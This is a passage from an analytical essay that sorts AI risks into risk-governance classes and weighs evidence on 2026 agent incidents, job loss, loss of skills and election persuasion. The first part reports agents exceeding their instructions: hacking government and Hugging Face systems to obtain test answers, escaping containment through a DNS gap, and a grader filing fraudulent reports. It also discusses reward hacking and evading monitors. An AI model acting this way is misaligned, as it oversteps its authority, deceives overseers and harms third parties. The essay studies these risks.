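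Also in June, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government revealed the breach in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as was known at that stage, the agent had not reached personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie, 2026). Emails and texts described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) point to delays within the Australian government as well.

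Similar incidents occurred at US agencies. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys to Department of Education data, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. Neither agency found that the agents had obtained anything secret.

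OpenAI's second pause in three months followed a different case. On 20 September, a research model assigned to gather information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot outside its closed environment. The Chinese business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later. But OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, while ChatGPT kept running.

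Anthropic also found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and traced them to badly configured networks at an outside testing partner. Its models had scanned real internet addresses and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. The two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

An agent that exceeds its instructions fits the Pythia class. The cause is established, but nobody can say how often it happens or how bad the worst case would be, because developers keep discovering earlier incidents. The main alternative classification is the normal area, since each known case did about as much damage as a minor hack. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* comes close to this view by treating such incidents as an internet security problem that many organisations have to solve together.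 But ordinary security depends on victims noticing intrusions, and several victims in the known cases failed to notice them.

### Why some researchers expect worse

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks the danger comes from how companies train agents. A scoring program rewards an agent for completing tasks. If the agent cheats and the program misses it, the cheating is rewarded too and becomes more likely. According to Forlini, Bengio suspects this happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct despite how the model had obtained the data.

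A second argument, called instrumental convergence, explains why a harmless goal could still lead to a catastrophe. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more money, computers and influence. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off. A system much more capable than its operators might hide such plans during testing and copy itself to other computers before anyone intervened.

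Bengio adds that trial and error does not work when people cannot survive or undo a mistake. The German Council had the same concern about global risks in 1998. In 2025 Bengio and several colleagues invoked the precautionary principle and proposed a different kind of system, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not pursue its own goals. The proposal's weak point is that customers pay for AI agents because they want systems that act.

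### Why others call the risk speculative

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war reflects how unpredictable events are, and more research won't remove much of that uncertainty. A 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth reflected only imprecise measurement, because the asteroid was either on a collision course or not. They put catastrophic misalignment in the second category and call it "speculative", since the true risk may be zero.

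Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that organisations don't give important decisions to untested systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and the maker would redesign it. A system would have to pass many such tests before anyone trusted it with a power grid. They accept that leading models already deceive people to some extent, but regard this as an engineering problem. AI also helps to detect deception, and developers can inspect a model's internals, which the model cannot easily prevent.

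They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better security for computer networks and infrastructure. Such defences work against criminals as well as misaligned AI. They worry that licences and bans on open models would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure, like the shared software in a driverless fleet.

The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Agents reached other people's computers though no one had decided to trust them, and developers took months to notice, so the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on came too late. But the damage stayed small, the companies eventually fixed the faults, and better website security would have stopped some of the agents.

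Giving a risk low priority because it is "speculative" is harder to defend. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this reasoning, and the asteroid example supports the objection. Astronomers took a 2% chance of an impact seriously because they did not know whether the true risk was zero. They also knew which measurements would settle the question, whereas researchers have found no equivalent for AI.

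### What experts estimated

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Both outcomes are defined by deaths, so the forecasts do not cover a takeover that killed few people.

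Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. They gave different groups different questions:

| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
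| The same as the first question, within 100 years | 5% |

The event in the second question is narrower than the one in the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the median answer was twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control apparently made it easier to imagine. Readers who see only "5%" or "10%" in a headline cannot tell how much the wording affected the number.

Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. In a later project by the same institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

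Severin Field's more recent survey, published in 2025, asked 111 AI experts about opinions and arguments. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas worried least. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who find the arguments weak don't study them. All of these surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

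Narayanan and Kapoor would give none of these numbers much weight. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no similar past events or precise model to work from, so they report personal judgements.

### Expected deaths when damage has no ceiling

Superforecasters put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 at 0.38%. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 30 million deaths, or roughly 390,000 a year over the 78 years from 2022. A 3% chance gives an expected 240 million deaths, or about 3.1 million a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate would justify a serious effort to reduce the risk, since 390,000 is about a third of the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

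The calculation becomes much less useful once people disagree about what to count. If AI took control but kept everyone alive, the expected deaths would be zero, although most people would consider that a catastrophe. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If there would otherwise be another million generations of 8 billion people, extinction would prevent 8 million billion lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it would mean an expected loss of 8 million lives. By this measure, preventing that tiny chance matters more than saving 7 million people who would otherwise certainly die this year.

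Suppose a government considers a licensing law for powerful AI models. A supporter who counts future generations and guesses that the law lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion will credit it with saving 8 million lives. An opponent who guesses that it raises the chance by the same amount, because it concentrates power, will blame it for 8 million deaths. No survey or experiment could detect a difference that small, and assuming more future generations makes both totals larger but provides no evidence about who is right.

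The Council's scheme avoids part of this problem because an assessor only needs to know that the damage is high. A government must still decide what probability to accept, since if it gave unlimited weight to the damage, it would have to ban anything with any chance of causing it.

### One risk in five classes

The first question in the decision tree is whether enough is known about a risk to classify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position implies that the answer for loss of control is no, so it would be classified as an unknown risk. The Council's advice for unknown risks, which includes making the surroundings more robust and setting up an early-warning system, is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

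People who think enough is known next have to consider whether the risk is intolerable. In October 2025 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Regulators treat risks in the intolerable area the same way. People who would let development continue have to assign the risk to one of the Council's classes. None of the people in the table uses these classes, but what they say or do implies one.

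| Class | View of the risk | Who implies it | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous damage, with a low and well-supported probability | Superforecasters, or developers who could prove their systems safe | Limit what any one system can reach |
| Cyclops | The worst case is extinction, but its probability is uncertain | Hinton | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Agents clearly escape control, but how far this could go is unknown | OpenAI, by pausing its training | Strict precaution, such as limits on where models run |
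| Pandora | The cause is plausible, and the damage would be worldwide and permanent | Bengio | Develop safer kinds of AI |
| Medusa | The danger is small and the public is too afraid | Yann LeCun, Donald Trump | Build confidence |

Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, said in 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. He presents this figure as a judgement, and a regulator who also saw it that way would fund research to produce a better estimate. LeCun, who, like Hinton, has won the Turing Award, has called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

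Medusa is the easiest class to reject because it requires experts to agree that the risk is low, and the surveys show that they don't. Damocles requires a well-supported probability, and a median of personal judgements is poor support, however good the forecasters are. OpenAI wants developers to produce safety cases like those for nuclear plants. These could eventually provide better support, but OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

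Cyclops fits better, because the death toll from extinction could not exceed the number of people now alive. But lasting loss of control could also leave people alive with little say over their future, and nobody has a good way to estimate that damage. This leaves Pandora and Pythia, and the choice between them depends on whether the cause is plausible or established.

### Whether the incidents establish a cause

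A path from today's agents to a lasting loss of control has at least four steps:

1. Training produces agents that pursue a task by means nobody authorised.
2. These agents escape from the environment meant to contain them.
3. They keep operating while people are trying to stop them.
4. People never regain control.

The 2026 incidents established the first two steps. In one, the agent broke into Hugging Face to obtain the hidden answers to a test, which resembled the paperclip story on a small scale. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a model developing malicious goals of its own. Instrumental convergence doesn't require malice, so this distinction matters less than it may seem to.

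There is little evidence for the third step. In most cases nobody was trying to stop the agent, because nobody had noticed it. The failure of OpenAI's kill switch in September is worrying, but it would be evidence of resistance only if the model had caused it. OpenAI later halted the model's training, and it considered the September escape less serious than the earlier ones. There is no evidence for the fourth step, and there could hardly be any before it was too late.

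The severe case therefore fits Pandora best, because there is some evidence for the cause, but nobody has observed the part that would make the damage permanent. Pythia is the next best fit. Someone who expects agents to become much more capable within a few years could reasonably argue that the first two steps are already evidence of the cause, and that only the size of the damage is unknown.

As with open-weight models, stronger evidence of the risk shouldn't lead to milder rules. Further incidents would therefore leave the risk in the Pandora class as long as the potential damage was worldwide and permanent.

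### When measuring a hazard changes it

Klinke and Renn expect research to move a risk towards a class with better-understood rules. This works if measuring a hazard doesn't change it. Reading a gauge doesn't make a river rise, for example, and inspecting a dam doesn't make its cracks harder to find. This assumption fails in several ways for AI agents.

Testing AI models has itself caused damage. OpenAI was testing the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's three escapes happened during safety evaluations. To find out if a model can hack, testers have to give it tools and a reason to use them, and a mistake in the network settings can then turn the test into a real attack.

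Models may also behave differently when tested. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a chemical.

Developers then use what they measure to change the model. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor notices 90 of these cases. The developer penalises them, and the monitor finds no cheating in the next version. The result would be the same whether the model stopped cheating in those 90 cases, leaving 10 undetected, or switched to methods the monitor misses and still cheats 100 times. According to 北京商报, the model that escaped on 20 September had already been trained with penalties for such escapes.

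Developers use AI models as automated graders because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write, but these graders can also misbehave. Forlini reports that on 6 October one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

Testing is still useful, since almost everything known about these incidents came from tests and monitoring. But a good test result shouldn't be enough to move the risk to a milder class. Developers can keep some tests out of training so that a model cannot adapt to them. They can also study a model's internal workings and let outsiders check the results.

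### Company pauses and the bills in Congress

Klinke and Renn's first two priorities for a Pandora risk are substitutes and containment, and companies have done much more about containment than about substitutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are a sensible response to the September escape. They protect against the escape routes OpenAI has thought of, but it had missed the DNS gap.

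The pause lasted eleven days, long enough to close a gap but hardly long enough to learn whether future systems will resist control. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was "confident" enough to resume, though it expects to pause again. Anthropic suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably cost the company more than the pause did. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

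A company that pauses for long may lose customers to one that doesn't, so stricter precautions need shared rules. OpenAI supports international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". In September, President Trump agreed with China's president Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

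Congress is considering three major AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Bill | What sets it apart | Use against a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on how the regulator uses its power to block models |
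| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model is released | May come too late for an escape during training |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Reaches training, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

The models that broke into Hugging Face and escaped in September were both unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped either. Evaluators inside the companies might have noticed some of the incidents earlier. Liability works for cases like the Medicare breach, where the victim can identify the company and the company can pay, but it would not help anyone after a lasting loss of control.

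Limits on how fast capabilities grow come closest to the containment that Klinke and Renn recommend for Pandora risks. They are also the hardest to justify to people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Reporting rules are easier to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers regardless of how AI develops. A duty to report within days would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach within days of learning of it.

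## Slow harms: job loss and loss of skills

Some harms from AI may have no clear beginning. An employer might gradually stop hiring beginners because software does their work, or doctors might slowly lose a skill they no longer practise. Because these harms are delayed, they seem to fit best in the Cassandra class, but that class also requires the probability and the damage to be both high and fairly well known.

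### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up.

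They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in those two groups in 2022, there were about 890 in 2026. There would have been about 1,100 if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three groups. The shortfall is about 210 jobs, or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

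The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, since dismissals and resignations did not rise. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with a task, employment is flat or rising, although newer data on how people use AI make this part of the pattern less clear. High interest rates would not obviously produce this difference between occupations, so the difference strengthens the evidence that AI is a cause.

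Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap in young people's employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Adjusting for education also shrinks the gap. In one analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group before the adjustment and 9 points after it. Graduate jobs may be declining for some reason other than AI, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach.

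*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by an average of about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI had risen most, and grew by about 3% where exposure had risen least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the fall in that same quarter of occupations was about 15%, so a slump confined to graduates would not explain the results.

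### Studies that find little effect

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes research with Yale's Budget Lab that found the mix of occupations in the American workforce stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

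These findings are compatible with the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% amounts to little more than 1% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in a national total.

The cause is harder to establish. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public records of employment by industry. It finds that by the end of 2025, employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, had fallen about 16% further for young workers than for older ones. But the same calculation gives about 15% and 18% for the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Perhaps young people suffer first whenever employers become cautious about hiring. However, older workers in exposed industries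 also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up.

Meng and Chen also found a gap of about 12% in a household survey, but it almost disappears when they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. They cite a 2026 Danish study that measured which workplaces had adopted AI and found no decline in early-career jobs that was specific to those workplaces.

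Comparisons with a past trend are weaker still. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. The researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US who calculated the shortfall caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

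### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs, which estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight showed a year-on-year fall.

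The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then fell behind. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers there who changed jobs moved into fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Rogelberg (2026), however, found in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast in August. Worldwide employment in call centres could still be falling if American companies are closing them at home and moving only some of the work abroad.

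The Philippine outsourcing industry has nevertheless lowered its job forecast. In 2022 it planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, or 14% to 26% fewer, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The industry association's president attributed the change to AI, shifts in what customers buy and competition from other countries. Most of the shortfall is in planned jobs that never existed, so nobody was dismissed from them.

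### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

The best evidence on loss of skills comes from software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), that directly tested whether doctors got worse at working without AI after using it. They measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI.

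In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points).

This observational study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. The patients may have differed between the periods, or something else may have changed in those months. For example, if doctors used the software for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer.

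A Norwegian trial planned in advance found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured skill by counting the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

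| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, and that their performance did not change significantly after it was removed. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point.

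The Polish and Norwegian studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. On this evidence, skill loss among doctors is possible but far from established.

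If doctors do lose skills, patients may not be harmed for a long time. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas unaided can still do well with the software running. The harm comes when the software fails or misses something that a practised doctor would have caught.

### A delay of ten years

Hiring fewer beginners could produce a much longer delay, because today's juniors become the experts of the future. Suppose a law firm hires 100 junior lawyers a year, and 30 of them become senior lawyers ten years later. In 2026 the firm gives some routine work to AI and cuts its hiring to 80 a year. It will still promote 30 people a year through 2035, so nothing seems wrong. From 2036 it will have only 24 to promote. If it then returns to hiring 100, promotions will stay at 24 a year until 2046, and the firm will have promoted 60 fewer senior lawyers in all.

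This is an almost pure case of the delay effect, because by the time the damage appears, another decade of it is unavoidable. The firm also has an excuse for waiting, since AI may be able to do the senior work by 2036. If it can, there would be no shortage, but fewer people would be able to check the AI's work.

### How small transfers of decisions could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about jobs much further, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over society without a sudden leap in AI or an AI system seizing control. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers and customers, which gives them a reason to consider people's interests. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. AI-made content could also come to dominate culture, and officials could rely on AI for decisions that citizens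 can no longer follow or influence.

Decisions could shift from people to AI without anyone intending it. A company that leaves decisions to people when AI is faster and cheaper may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose an organisation gives AI a tenth of its staff's remaining decisions each year. Each year's change is small, but after seven years staff make fewer than half of the original decisions, and after twenty years about 12%. Each step is easy to reverse at first, but becomes harder to reverse once the people who knew how to make those decisions have left.

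Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a shock, which follows smaller harms that make one another worse: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights. The account by Kulveit and colleagues requires no shock, because institutions could keep working smoothly while no longer serving people. In both accounts, job loss matters for more than the lost wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places job loss on a path that ends with people unable to afford basic necessities.

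Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, people hardly resist as their influence shrinks, whereas he argues that real people form movements, change laws and refuse to use technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He also thinks that fear of AI could cause serious conflict before AI itself does much harm, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

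He is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But opposition can last for decades and still fail, as it largely has with climate change. And if the accounts are correct, people will have less power to resist as AI replaces their work, because a strike does little damage to an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Predictions about resistance therefore depend on when it starts. The evidence doesn't yet show the wide displacement that both accounts assume.

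### Why Cassandra is a poor fit

The criteria support roughly these scores:

| Criterion | Job loss | Loss of skills | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Disputed: from slower careers to mass unemployment | Small while the software works, serious if it fails | Very high |
| Probability of occurrence | High for some jobs, uncertain for mass unemployment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
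| Incertitude | High | High | Very high |
| Ubiquity | Worldwide but uneven | Wherever people rely on the software | Worldwide |
| Persistency | Years, sometimes a whole career | Until people retrain | Possibly permanent |
| Reversibility | Partly: a lost start is hard to make up | Yes, while teachers remain | Possibly not |
| Delay effect | Months to years | Months for a practised skill, a decade or more for missing experts | Years to decades |
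| Violation of equity | High: workers lose while owners and customers gain | Moderate: patients bear the risk | High |
| Potential of mobilization | High | Low | Low so far |

Job loss does not meet most of the criteria for the Cassandra class. Economists disagree about how much job loss has occurred and whether AI is the cause. The first measurable gap appeared within about three years of ChatGPT's release, so a politician could face the consequences before the next election. Brookings mentions growing public anxiety, so people are not ignoring the warnings.

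Pythia is the closest fit of the six classes, because software can clearly replace some work but nobody knows how many jobs will go or how bad the result will be. Medusa is the main alternative. It might have seemed the better fit in October 2025, when the public was worried and the national figures showed almost no effect, but an official who only reassured people then would have missed the growing gap among the young.

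Gradual loss of influence is a Pandora risk because its cause is only plausible and the damage could be worldwide and permanent, although the delay is long enough for the Cassandra class. The shortage of future experts comes closest to Cassandra, and would belong to that class if researchers could show that it is likely and would do great damage.

The typology has a gap for slow harms with poor evidence. Delay determines a risk's class only when experts already know the probability and the damage. Evidence is often poor because a harm is slow, and such a harm is classed as Pythia or Pandora. The advice for those classes is about precaution, not about politicians' lack of interest in the distant future.

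### One person's loss and another's gain

Even with perfect forecasts, people would still disagree about whether job loss counts as damage. Suppose a company employs 100 people in customer support at €30,000 a year each. It replaces 40 of them with AI that costs €400,000 a year, saving €800,000 a year. Thirty of the 40 find new jobs at 10% less pay, and ten never work again. The 40 workers together lose €390,000 a year.

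The company gains about twice as much as the workers lose. An economist could call this progress, particularly if customers get lower prices. A trade union could agree on every number and still point to ten people who have lost their livelihoods. IRGC would call this an ambiguous risk, and it advises a broad public discussion about what people are willing to accept. That is more useful than the strict precaution advised for Pythia risks, because limiting where companies may use AI would also prevent the gains.

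The ambiguity extends across borders, since moving a call-centre job from Ohio to Manila harms one worker and benefits another. There is less ambiguity about the loss of skills, because hardly anyone benefits when doctors get worse at spotting disease, or about the loss of human influence, which few people would welcome.

### Funds, retraining and practice without AI

Job loss isn't a Cassandra risk, but some of the remedies Klinke and Renn list for that class could suit it, especially funds and continuous risk reduction. The German Advisory Council on Global Change's *Environmental liability funds* (2000) discusses funds for victims who cannot hold an individual polluter liable. Young people who never get a job offer are in a similar position, because they can't identify the employer who would have hired them. In the customer-support example, the company could cover the workers' entire loss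 and still keep €410,000 a year, but it has no reason to unless a law or contract requires it.

Most existing help is for people who had a job and lost it. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past earnings. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps pay for retraining and job searches, normally covers cases in which at least 200 workers lose their jobs. Neither does much for graduates who can't get hired, although the payroll data suggest that the harm falls on them.

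Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. Jobs also provide experience. But not every former office worker would want a care job, and a government would first have to tax the gains. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI or interest rates are to blame, since young people would need the jobs just as much either way.

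Retraining helps only if the new skills stay in demand. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Few translators can become machine-learning programmers, and according to Revelio Labs, call-centre workers rarely move into better-paid fields.

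Continuous reduction is harder to apply to job loss than to a chemical. The nearest equivalent to a safer substitute chemical would be AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Governments could favour such AI through taxes or subsidies, but the same chatbot can be used for both purposes within an hour, so officials would have trouble telling the two uses apart.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI. Such monitoring can help people notice damage sooner, although it cannot shorten the delay between cause and damage.

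The obvious precaution against losing skills is regular practice without AI, and the Norwegian trial gives an idea of the risk to patients. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they used the software, so they could miss polyps in about eight patients for every hundred practice examinations without it. Experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so a hospital could ask them to work without it one day a week at little apparent risk to patients. For beginners, a second doctor or the software could check recordings of their unaided examinations.

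## AI persuasion and fake media in elections

AI's influence on elections may belong in the Medusa class, which covers risks that alarm the public although experts find little harm. Most Americans expect AI to mislead voters, but researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections found few signs that it had changed a result. Chatbots have since persuaded people better than champion debaters did, so it is less clear what experts should conclude.

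### How worried the public is

Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85% of Americans thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about that year's elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, *Majority of Americans concerned about AI spreading false information in 2024 election* (Barnabi) reported that nearly six in ten expected AI tools to increase the spread of false information. These two polls don't show that concern rose, because a person can expect AI to spread some falsehoods without expecting more falsehoods overall. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) is better evidence of rising concern because it repeats a question. The share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026.

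AI is not most people's main worry about elections. When Marist Poll asked about the biggest threat to safe elections, 26% chose misleading information of any kind and 33% chose voter fraud. In January 2020, before chatbots became popular, misleading information came first with 35%.

*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) describes a poll in which 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. That number is hard to interpret, since people who still believe a fake won't report it.

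Legislation is better evidence of mobilization than polls, which measure worry rather than the social conflict and distress covered by the Council's mobilization criterion. By June 2026, more than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to the legal guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

### What AI did in the 2024 elections

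Before the 2024 vote, many experts warned that the "first AI election" could bring a flood of fabricated evidence and deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings), according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

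The predicted surge of AI-generated election misinformation did not happen in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive voters, and most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no good evidence that AI had measurably changed any election result.

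These reviews could count only the fakes that people noticed, and none compared voters who had seen a fake with similar voters who had not. They are good evidence that there was no flood of fakes, but weaker evidence that AI changed no votes.

### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a human or an AI persuader. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

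| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

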